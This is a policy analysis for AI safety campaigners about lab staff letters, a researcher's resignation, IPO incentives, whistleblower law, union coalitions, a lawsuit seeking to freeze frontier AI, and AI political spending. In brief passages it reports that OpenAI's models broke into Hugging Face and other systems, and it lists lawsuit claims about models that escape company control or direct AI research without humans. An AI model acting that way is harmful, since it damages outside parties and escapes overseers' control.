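| October 2025 | A conditional ban on developing superintelligence | Many public figures, but only 6 current staff at Anthropic, 5 at Google DeepMind and 4 at OpenAI |
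| July 2026 | International tools for pacing automated AI development | 1,134 staff on the first day: 533 at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and 18 elsewhere |

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter by Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, according to Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency*. The signatories said employees should be free to go to the public until such a process existed. Six of the 13 withheld their names, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who gave his. OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline, The Decoder reported, but a company-run hotline doesn't help someone who thinks the company's leaders are the problem.

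The statement supporting SB 1047 appeared while the bill awaited Governor Newsom's decision, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Its most valuable signers were the 37 who worked at companies opposing the bill, a count that Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* takes from the San Francisco Standard. Their public disagreement with their employers gave lawmakers reason to doubt that the companies spoke for their engineers. The bill's supporters cited this backing, and *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* lists more than 120 lab employees among the bill's backers, alongside unions, artists and youth leaders. Newsom still vetoed the bill. The staff could rebut the claim that AI experts opposed the bill, but they could do little to answer his objection to judging models by cost and computing power.

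The 2025 statement on superintelligence shows how few employees will endorse a ban on what their employer is trying to build. The Future of Life Institute counts six signatories from Anthropic, which had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and was hiring fast, so the six were well under 1% of its staff.

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, did far better. The counts in the table come from akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the list from that day. The total later reached 1,324, according to Willison. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees two months after the launch, so its 533 first-day signers were around 10% of the company, or slightly more if it grew during those months. A similar percentage would mean little for Google or Meta, where most people don't work on frontier models. Anthropic also had more signers than OpenAI, but that doesn't prove its staff are more worried, since the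 two companies differ in size and employees may have recruited their colleagues.

Signing was also much safer this time. Amodei signed the statement, as did at least four other Anthropic co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI said in its response, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, that the world might at some point need to pace AI development. Sam Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the total, signed anonymously, so some employees evidently saw a risk in openly agreeing with their own bosses.

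The request was also mild. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, but didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought so much agreement between bitter rivals was itself a warning.

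The 70 signers who left comments disagreed about how urgent the problem was. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. His colleague Francesca Surraco wanted binding oversight immediately because she thought voluntary commitments weren't enough. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Few criticised their own employer directly, though Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to the race.

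A campaigner who told lawmakers that 533 Anthropic employees want to stop would therefore misrepresent those employees. The campaigner could accurately say that they want governments to be able to slow the industry down, and that would still be useful. A campaign could then ask Amodei, who also signed, which tools he would accept and whether Anthropic would submit to them.

The number of signers from Anthropic rose from six in 2025 to 533 in 2026. In 2026 the demand was also weaker, leaders signed, and OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Nobody can say how much each of these changes mattered. But a campaign that wants many staff to sign should probably ask for something their managers can also support. If it wants to show that staff disagree with their managers, it has to accept fewer signatures.

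### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, he had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he joined for its reputation for safety. A week before he left, he moved to research on making models safer, but the change didn't relieve what he called a "feeling of impending doom".

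In September 2026, about six weeks after the statement, he announced on X that he had resigned. He criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff did understand the danger, but had convinced themselves that they had to win the race because nobody else would be as responsible. He urged researchers at the labs to consider calling for different conditions instead of carrying on because "it's happening anyway".

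Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested (become his to keep). He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, a competitor, but he was just as critical of OpenAI. Because he left so close to the vesting date, it is hard to argue that he was exaggerating the technology's power to promote it, a common suspicion about warnings from inside the labs.

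In the same interview, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared it would, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pushing ahead. A campaign that quotes his post should also quote these remarks. He warned about where the race leads and reported no misconduct, so his evidence supports rules for every lab much better than it supports singling out Anthropic. He called for coordination between companies and perhaps a temporary pause in improving models' capabilities, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

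*Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reports that one man's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. That is a large effect for someone who disclosed no documents.

Some of the most useful evidence came from employees who stayed. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic team leader, wrote in a personal capacity that employees worried more the more senior they were. Lawmakers can ask Hubinger and Marks what they are seeing now, whereas a former employee's knowledge will soon be out of date.

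### What the listing did to employees' incentives

Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion share options at an average price of $2.91, plus other awards equivalent to more than 1.1 billion shares. Together these were worth over $270 billion at the closing price of $97.17 on the first day of trading, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026).

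Nobody outside the company knows how that wealth is divided. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reports that Hill, a private-share marketplace, estimated that about 5,100 employees held more than $1 million each, about 2,800 held more than $10 million, and nearly 600 held more than $100 million. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) gives an average of over $40 million, with at least 400 early employees at $100 million or more. Yet Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* cites an earlier figure, also attributed to Hill, of only about 50 people above $100 million. A campaign can safely say most of the staff became rich on paper, but it shouldn't present any of these counts as fact.

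The money affects employees differently depending on how much of it they already own. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, options held by staff had gained $119 billion in value as of 30 September, and about $73 billion of that had vested. Employees would generally have to stay to receive the other $46 billion. Recent recruits therefore have the most to lose by resigning, as Coxon did.

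Long-serving staff can leave and keep their vested shares, but they still lose if the share price falls. A fall of 0.5%, the average in Brayden King's study of boycotts, would cost someone with $10 million in Anthropic shares $50,000 on paper. They might not care much about that, but a law that stopped the company from building its next models could cost them far more. Even employees who plan to give their money away have a reason to want the company to do well, because the value of their donations depends on the share price, and Anthropic will match some employees' donations of shares three to one.

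Wealth can also make people more independent. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day, and may sell up to another 35% after the company reports its fiscal 2026 results. A researcher who has sold a few million dollars of shares no longer needs the salary. If money keeps worried staff quiet, more of them should speak out or leave in 2027. If few do, loyalty or agreement with the company's strategy is the more likely explanation.

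### Whether harsh criticism drives staff away

Karthik Tadepalli thinks campaigners worry too much about offending sympathetic employees. In *The pro-Anthropic protest* (Tadepalli, 2026), he complains that the protest on the day of the listing was too friendly to the company, and compares it with the 2022 University of California graduate student strike, which he helped to organise. Most of the students he spoke to liked their academic advisers and feared that striking would hurt the relationship. The organisers explained that the dispute was collective, not personal, without softening their message, and he says every professor he talked to understood. He expects Anthropic staff who fear recursive self-improvement to understand too.

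The comparison is encouraging, but the professors had less at stake. The strikers wanted the university to treat them better and weren't asking their advisers to give up their research. A ban on recursive self-improvement would end some Anthropic employees' projects and could cut the value of their shares. The strikers could also stop working, which put pressure on the university whatever the professors thought. Campaigners outside a lab can't do this, so they depend more on goodwill. The professors who talked to a strike organiser may also have been the more sympathetic ones.

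Tadepalli also sets out the opposing view. An aggressive campaign might alienate employees who care about safety, and it would make it easier for managers to dismiss the campaigners as enemies, so it could make sense to be tough with regulators and earnest with staff. On this view, a few friendly signs at a protest are an easy way to keep the goodwill of potential witnesses and whistleblowers.

Something like that dismissal may already have happened. Tadepalli quotes a New York Times article by Jasmine Sun, published the day before the listing. Sun wrote that some anxious employees had asked whether Anthropic should stop training better models even if OpenAI didn't. Amodei rejected the idea and "urged staff members to stop listening to outside activists", arguing that Anthropic had to keep winning to keep the world safe. If her account is right, the activists' arguments were reaching employees,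 since Amodei would have had little reason to warn staff about activists they were ignoring. Her account doesn't show whether a gentler campaign would have persuaded more employees, or whether Amodei would have tolerated one.

The rest of the evidence is thin. Coxon accused his colleagues of gambling with everyone's lives, and Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed with much of what he said, so harsh criticism doesn't always make staff defend their company. But Coxon was a colleague, had given up his shares, and credited Anthropic's employees with understanding the danger. Staff might have reacted differently to the same words from an outside protester. The experiments by Simpson and colleagues on radical protest measured opinion among the public, not among employees of the company under attack. The four staff statements differ more in their demands than in how angry they were, so they don't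 settle how tone affects staff either.

Softening the message also has drawbacks. He argues that reporters who see protesters joking with the company's staff will take the dispute for a squabble among insiders. A campaign for a law needs the public and lawmakers to understand the danger, and it can accept losing a few friends inside the lab to get there. A campaign to get Anthropic to change a policy voluntarily depends more on the company's staff, so it has more reason to be careful.

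Either kind of campaign can be severe about a company's decisions without claiming that its employees are indifferent or dishonest.

### Whistleblower protection

California's SB 53 gives lab employees their clearest legal protection. It protects covered employees who report that a frontier developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules. The developer may not punish them for these reports or use a contract to prevent them from reporting. They can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, their own manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, and the company may have to pay their legal fees if they win.

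SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* included a recruiter and an account executive, whom the law probably wouldn't cover. Coxon's pretraining job might not have qualified either, though his last week in safety research might have. The law also doesn't list journalists, campaigners or the public among those who may receive a protected report. It grants part of what the 2024 letter on warnings asked for, but not the freedom to go public when other routes fail.

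Other employees have some protection. California's general whistleblower law covers staff in any job who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. Now that Anthropic has public shareholders, federal law also protects employees who report suspected shareholder fraud, which could include false statements to investors about safety. New York's RAISE Act adds no protection. Anthropic's RSP limits its non-disparagement clauses, but it is only a company policy, and employees still have their ordinary duties to protect trade secrets.

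When a worried employee contacts a campaign, the campaign should suggest that they talk to an independent lawyer before it accepts any documents. It should also explain that the law may protect a report to the Attorney General but not the same report to the campaign. It shouldn't promise secrecy it can't guarantee, because a subpoena like the one OpenAI sent the Midas Project could expose its sources. For the same reason, it should keep only the identifying details it needs.

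## Keeping AI ethics groups and labour unions in the coalition

Lab employees can tell lawmakers what happens inside a company, but they are too few to swing an election. Unions have members in almost every district. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, represents nearly 15 million workers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026). Its California federation has 2.3 million.

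In February 2026 the California federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, used those numbers to make a threat that no AI safety group could make. She warned Governor Newsom, whom many people expect to run for president in 2028, that union members would have little reason to go door to door for a candidate who ignored the danger to their jobs, as CalMatters' *Union leaders have a message for Newsom* (2026) reported.

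Unions and AI ethics groups also have credibility on harms that have already happened. A lawmaker who doubts that AI could end humanity may still listen to Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president. She described a worker who reported feeling ill, was told by an AI system to keep working or risk dismissal, and died. But many of these groups don't want to work with any frontier lab, so a campaign that seems close to Anthropic could lose them.

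### Why they distrust the labs

AI ethics groups' oldest objection is that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and three co-authors made it in March 2023, after the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They complained that the letter addressed none of the harm companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale. Heidy Khlaaf makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's safety policies. The AI Now Institute notes that people have already used Claude to commit fraud, to try to write malware and to steal data from the Mexican government.

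Safety campaigners can reply that lawmakers can address both present harms and future risks. In September 2024, while SB 1047 was on his desk, Newsom signed two bills that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA had made a priority. As SAG-AFTRA explains, one requires anyone using a digital copy of a dead performer to get the estate's consent, and the other restricts contracts that let a studio replace a living performer's work with a digital copy. The safety bill evidently didn't keep them from becoming law. The July 2026 break-ins also make the two kinds of harm harder to separate, because the companies whose systems the models entered were victims at the time, whatever the incidents suggest about future loss of control.

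But the critics describe the safety bills accurately. California's SB 53 deals with catastrophes and does nothing for someone unfairly fired by an algorithm. Telling a union that the law protects everyone from disaster doesn't answer its complaint that its members need help now.

The next objection is that "safety" is marketing. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause alone, Khlaaf said the company was shedding the "veneer of safety" it had used to sell itself and wanted to show customers that it was "open for business". That explanation doesn't fit well with Anthropic losing its Pentagon contract at about the same time by refusing the military's terms. But campaigners don't have to settle Anthropic's motives with Khlaaf, because a law that requires testing binds companies whatever their motives. People who think safety promises are advertising have an especially good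 reason to want such a law.

Public Citizen, a consumer group, accuses the whole industry of hypocrisy. In 2026 dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, published an open letter about the dangers of their own technology. Public Citizen replied that the industry had spent years trying to block regulation, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*. The group's JB Branch said that "Big Tech" had fought "tooth and nail against meaningful regulation", and he named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as companies whose models had attacked others. The claim about regulation is an unfair description of Anthropic's position on state bills, because the company endorsed SB 53 and supported audits in Illinois and independent evaluations in Massachusetts. Anthropic's leaked federal bill gave critics a better argument. *Anthropic's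 leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that the bill put a company long seen as promoting safety on the defensive.

Unions also object that a safety-focused lab threatens jobs as much as any other. Training a model to refuse to help make weapons doesn't make it less able to replace a clerk. Shuler cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could displace about 7% of American workers within ten years.

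Writers and musicians have a more specific grievance. A federal judge found that training Claude on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that building and keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, which the court approved on 20 July 2026, according to Fox Rothschild's *All Shook Up* (2026). In October the owners of 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley sued the company over its use of the lyrics. Anthropic says it will defend that case fully.

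The investigative journalist John Carreyrou has called the pirated books Anthropic's "original sin". He and three other writers sued Anthropic and five other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta (Business Standard, *OpenAI, xAI, Google sued for training chatbots with 'pirated books'*). They objected that authors in the earlier case would receive about $3,000 per work, only 2% of the legal maximum.

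Safety campaigners have no good defence of Anthropic on jobs or copyright, but they don't need one. They can say that SB 53 leaves both questions to other laws, and that a union can support it while suing or striking against the companies it covers. This argument only works if the campaign hasn't already presented Anthropic as the industry's good company, because authors whose books were in Anthropic's pirated library will reasonably question that description.

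Safety campaigners disagree among themselves about sales to the military. Some admire Anthropic for losing a contract over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But the company's limits allow its models to help select targets if a person approves the strike, and in 2024 it asked California to exclude military and intelligence work from SB 1047's definition of critical harm. Campaigners can answer that limits are better than none and that state laws have little power over the armed forces. These answers are unlikely to satisfy allies who oppose any military use of AI.

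### Where the groups have worked together

SAG-AFTRA's support for SB 1047 is the best-known case of cooperation. The union represents about 160,000 performers and other media workers. It stayed out of the debate while the bill was in the legislature, then wrote to Newsom on 9 September 2024 urging him to sign. Two women's groups, the National Organization for Women and Fund Her, also sent letters, which The Verge published in *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024). More than 120 actors and producers followed with their own letter, according to the National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*.

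Anthropic had finished bargaining over the bill by then, and Dario Amodei had told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Nothing suggests that the company's involvement attracted the union or put it off. But by the time the union arrived, the sponsors had already agreed to weaken the bill's penalties. A union involved from the start might have resisted some concessions or insisted on something for its own members.

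Newsom signed SAG-AFTRA's two bills on digital copies, then vetoed SB 1047. The union had campaigned for its own bills throughout, but its only help with SB 1047 was a letter at the end. This suggests that campaigners shouldn't expect a union that endorses a bill late to put its full political strength behind it. The comparison doesn't prove that earlier help would have saved SB 1047, because the bills also had different opponents.

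The groups have a clearer common interest in stopping weak federal rules from overriding state laws. In 2025, unions and safety groups both opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Anthropic opposed it too, which probably helped, because it showed members of Congress that a company subject to state laws didn't want them abolished.

In April 2026 the AFL-CIO and 39 other groups told Congress that any new federal AI law must put labour protections first (Elletson, 2026, *Unions Ask Congress To Enact Worker-Friendly AI Legislation*). That week, at an event in Washington, Crystal Weise of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute argued that federal, state and local governments all need to protect workers. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, also spoke, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Preemption of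 State AI Laws Threaten Worker Safety* (2026). The privacy group EPIC has opposed every attempt by the Trump administration to preempt state AI laws since December 2025.

A narrower preemption bill could split this alliance. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would limit the new duties states can impose on AI developers. Broadband Breakfast says it would preserve general laws, protections for children and state rules for businesses that use AI. A state could still require employers to have a person check an algorithm's decision to fire someone, but it couldn't pass a new law requiring audits of frontier labs. Unions would lose little and might see no reason to fight the bill. Anthropic's leaked draft had the same scope, so on this issue the lab's involvement made the coalition easier to divide.

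The split could also come from safety groups, which might accept a federal bill with strong rules for frontier models even if it cancelled state laws on workplace surveillance.

On workplace bills, unions have made progress without relying on a lab. The Los Angeles Times' *Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom, California lawmakers* (2026) described three that Gonzalez's federation was backing:

- SB 947 would require human oversight when an employer uses an algorithm to justify disciplining or dismissing someone.
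- SB 951 would require 90 days' notice of AI-related layoffs affecting at least 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever is less.
- AB 1331 would let workers remove surveillance devices before entering bathrooms and certain staff areas, with a $500 penalty for employers who break the rule.

Gonzalez said unions often hear that they should work things out with business first. She called that a dead end, because they would be "working with bosses who want no guardrails". Newsom vetoed some labour-backed AI bills in 2025, but on 30 September 2026 he signed several sponsored by the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which called them the first of their kind in the country. The federation's pressure on Newsom, a likely presidential candidate, may have helped. A lab's endorsement would have added little, since these bills regulate how employers use AI, not how labs build it.

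Some union leaders now talk about AI catastrophe themselves. In September 2026 Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, said warnings that rogue AI could extinguish humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction". She called on policymakers to make safety the priority, VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’* reported. Campaigners can now appeal to some unions on the basis of a shared concern.

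### The lawsuit against five developers

On 12 November 2026 four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX Super Intelligence (the company behind Grok) in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs were Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. No union joined them, but Irreplaceable's director, Phil Aroneanu, said workers, parents and teachers were already raising the alarm.

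The California nonprofits want the court to bar each company they sued from developing or deploying AI more capable than its best system on the day they filed suit. They also want the court to stop AI systems from carrying out or directing research into more capable ones without human control, as EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reported.

The case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows lawsuits over unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

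- recursive self-improvement;
- trying to build AI as capable as people, or more so;
- releasing powerful models that could cause a catastrophe;
- releasing models that break into outsiders' computers;
- releasing models that could slip out of the company's control.

The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance and say it conflicts with SB 53. The SB 53 argument looks weak, because the law assumes that developers will continue to build frontier models.

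The plaintiffs justify suing all five companies together mostly by what the companies have in common. They say that competition pushes every developer towards more capable AI, that none has a realistic plan to prevent harm, and that none fully understands its own systems. In their joint press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit*, they gave no separate reason for including Anthropic.

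Some of their evidence comes from Anthropic's own frank statements. They quote Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". They also cite a filing from two days earlier, in which Anthropic told the Securities and Exchange Commission that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). These statements are fair evidence that the company knew of the danger. Citing them could also lead other labs to say less about it, though investors in a public company can sue if it hides serious risks from them.

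The tactical advantage of suing all the developers is that none of the five defendants in San Francisco can complain of being singled out in quite the way OpenAI did in an earlier case. In September, Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company wanted policies for "the entire AI industry – not just one company", as Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported.

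There can be good reasons to sue one company over something it did. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in September, under the same California law, because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. It asked the court to forbid the use of OpenAI's technology to enter other people's systems without permission. That demand responds to a specific act by OpenAI and doesn't imply that the company's rivals are safe.

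The freeze would affect the five companies unequally, however. Each would have to stop at its own best model, so a court order would preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead on 12 November. If Anthropic were ahead in some field, xAI couldn't legally catch up. Campaigners who want a halt may accept this in exchange for a quick stop, but the companies that are behind would probably object.

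The plaintiffs must also show they are entitled to sue. California's law generally requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, and these plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with AI risks. 24 Chasa's *Организации съдят пет AI гиганта с искане да спрат развитието на технологията*, a Bulgarian report based on Politico's, says the case will test how far groups that haven't suffered direct harm can bring such claims. As of 13 November, Bot Mutiny had found no formal response from any defendant and no ruling. Meta declined to comment.

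Whatever the court decides, the plaintiffs have shown that groups with different priorities can make the same demand. The Heat Initiative talked about chatbots that encourage children to kill themselves, while the Alliance for Secure AI talked about companies handing AI research over to AI. Neither group had to adopt the other's reasons, or agree with it about which lab behaves best.

### Shared demands without shared endorsements

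A mixed coalition can use the same approach for a bill. Its members sign a short list of demands, and each explains them in its own words. The coalition doesn't praise any lab in its joint statements or put a lab's logo on its letters. If Encode wants to thank Anthropic for supporting a bill, it does so in its own name, and SAG-AFTRA can still criticise Anthropic's treatment of creative work the same day.

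The coalition's list of demands should contain something each member needs. Whistleblower protection is a good candidate, because SB 53 protects only some of a lab's staff. Unions have long experience of defending workers who report dangers, and safety groups need more people inside labs to be able to speak. Disclosure is another good candidate, because one bill could require it from both employers, as the AFL-CIO wants, and AI developers, as safety groups want. In the AFL-CIO's survey of more than 1,200 workers, 94% said employers should tell them if AI is monitoring them, but only 7% said their employer had done so.

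Safety groups should also help with bills that matter mainly to their partners. If they ask a union to lobby for incident reports from frontier labs, they can testify for a bill requiring notice of AI-related layoffs. This takes time and may lose them some support among business-friendly lawmakers. Separate bills that the groups all support will often be easier to pass than one large bill with every group's demands, which would attract more opponents.

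Coalition members need to agree on how they will bargain before a lab makes an offer. One group can talk to Anthropic for the whole coalition, but the others should see the lab's proposed amendments and have time to object before the sponsors accept them. The coalition should also decide in advance which demands nobody may trade away. If Anthropic offers its support in return for narrower whistleblower protection, as it did over SB 1047, the unions' partners should tell them before the bill is amended.

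The same agreement should cover preemption. Unions would promise not to support a federal bill that spares workplace laws but cancels state rules for frontier labs, and safety groups would promise not to accept one that keeps the frontier lab rules but cancels the workplace laws. Some members may eventually want to break the promise to take a good offer, but requiring them to tell their partners first would at least give the rest of the coalition time to respond.

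## Taking a lab's money for elections and for advocacy

Coalition partners will also want to know who funds each other's work. Labs, their executives and their investors are some of the largest donors in AI politics. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from them to super PACs and non-profits ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, including gifts from Anthropic and from OpenAI's leaders. A safety campaign that takes a lab's money can do more, but it will have to convince lawmakers and allies that it would still criticise the donor.

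### How the money moves

A company can give to a 501(c)(4), which can spend the money on polls, events and advertisements about AI policy, or pass it to allied super PACs without naming the company. A network of these groups often has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans.

Investors and executives launched Leading the Future in August 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. The main super PAC funds Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. A non-profit arm, Build American AI, runs issue ads. The network had raised more than $125 million by February 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight*. NOTUS reported that this figure was the network's own count for the second half of 2025 and included its non-profits. The super PACs' filings showed $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Government's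 *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026), so outsiders could check only about 40% of the claimed sum.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave Leading the Future $25 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, gave a combined $50 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI says the Brockmans gave as private individuals.

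Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) non-profit with three linked super PACs, to oppose Leading the Future. Jobs and Democracy PAC backs Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC backs Republicans, and Public First PAC works with both parties. Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

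The two networks disagree less than their advertisements suggest. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) found that both support some safeguards and differ most over whether federal law should override state law. Even on that question, Carson accepts preemption in return for a comprehensive federal law.

### What Anthropic gave

Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action on 12 February. Journalists assumed the money was for elections. Bloomberg Government's headline, for example, was *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*. Two months later, Anthropic told the newsletter Transformer that it had barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, the company disclosed this only after the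 newsletter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors.

Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected the earlier reports. According to Transformer, the mistake probably helped the group, because politicians and other donors believed a rich company was ready to match Leading the Future. If so, Anthropic's name helped in the elections even though its money couldn't be spent on them.

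On 21 July Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million. It said neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election to federal, state or local office.

The restriction only partly separates Anthropic's money from elections. Lawyers usually interpret the limit on a 501(c)(4)'s election work as less than half of its spending. Suppose a group raises and spends $60 million from donors who allow it to spend on elections. It has to keep its election spending under $30 million. If a lab then adds $20 million for public education only, total spending rises to $80 million and the limit rises to $40 million. The lab's money doesn't pay for election advertisements, but the group can spend up to $10 million more of its other donors' money on them.

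Public education can also look like campaigning. Public First Action ran ads that said New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked people to call him about AI safeguards. Transformer notes that such an ad doesn't necessarily count as political activity under tax rules, because it doesn't tell anyone how to vote.

Anthropic's executives and staff can give their own money to elections. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First PAC. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations from Anthropic employees directly to political campaigns by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000. OpenAI employees had given more than $300,000. A campaign that treats Brockman's gift as OpenAI's should also treat Amodei's as Anthropic's, or treat both as personal.

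Critics cite these donations as evidence of regulatory capture, so it matters how much of Public First Action's money came from Anthropic.

| Date in 2026 | Public First Action's funds | Anthropic's gifts so far | Anthropic's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Nearly $50 million raised, according to Carson | $20 million | About 40%, if Carson's figure includes the gift |
| April | More than $50 million in hand | $20 million | Below 40% of all money raised |
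| 30 June | More than $80 million raised | $20 million | Below 25% |
| 21 July | More than $100 million, adding the new gift to June's total | $40 million | Below 40% |

The February figure is the least certain, because the group wouldn't tell Transformer whether Carson was counting the non-profit or the super PACs. The April figure comes from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and leaves out money the group had already spent. The June total is the group's own, reported in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* attributes half of the $80 million to Anthropic, but it seems to compare Anthropic's July total with the group's June total.

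Anthropic was therefore the largest known donor but probably never gave most of the money. Nobody outside the group can say who gave the rest. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million from the non-profit's anonymous donors had reached the super PACs. If the group respected the restriction, none of that money came from Anthropic.

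In June, Public First Action also gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that spent the same amount helping Manny Rutinel in a Colorado primary. Neither group announced this before the vote, according to Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC*. It was legal, but voters couldn't know that an AI policy group was paying. It was a bad decision for a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its main AI policy issue.

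Leading the Future has faced a similar complaint. The Campaign Legal Center told the Federal Election Commission that Think Big and American Mission had each concealed who made their advertisements by sending more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

### The Bores race

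The two networks fought hardest over the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One of the candidates, Alex Bores, had written the RAISE Act as a state legislator. By mid-February, Leading the Future's side had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Public First Action's Democratic super PAC was spending $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

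By the vote on 23 June, super PACs that favoured AI safety rules had spent $19 million for Bores, and Leading the Future had spent $8 million against him (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won 39% of the vote. Neither network had spent heavily to elect Lasher, and he promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores.

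Leading the Future could say that it had beaten a leading author of AI legislation, but it failed if it wanted one fewer supporter of regulation in Congress. Public First Action's side spent more than twice as much and its candidate lost, but the winner shared his AI policy.

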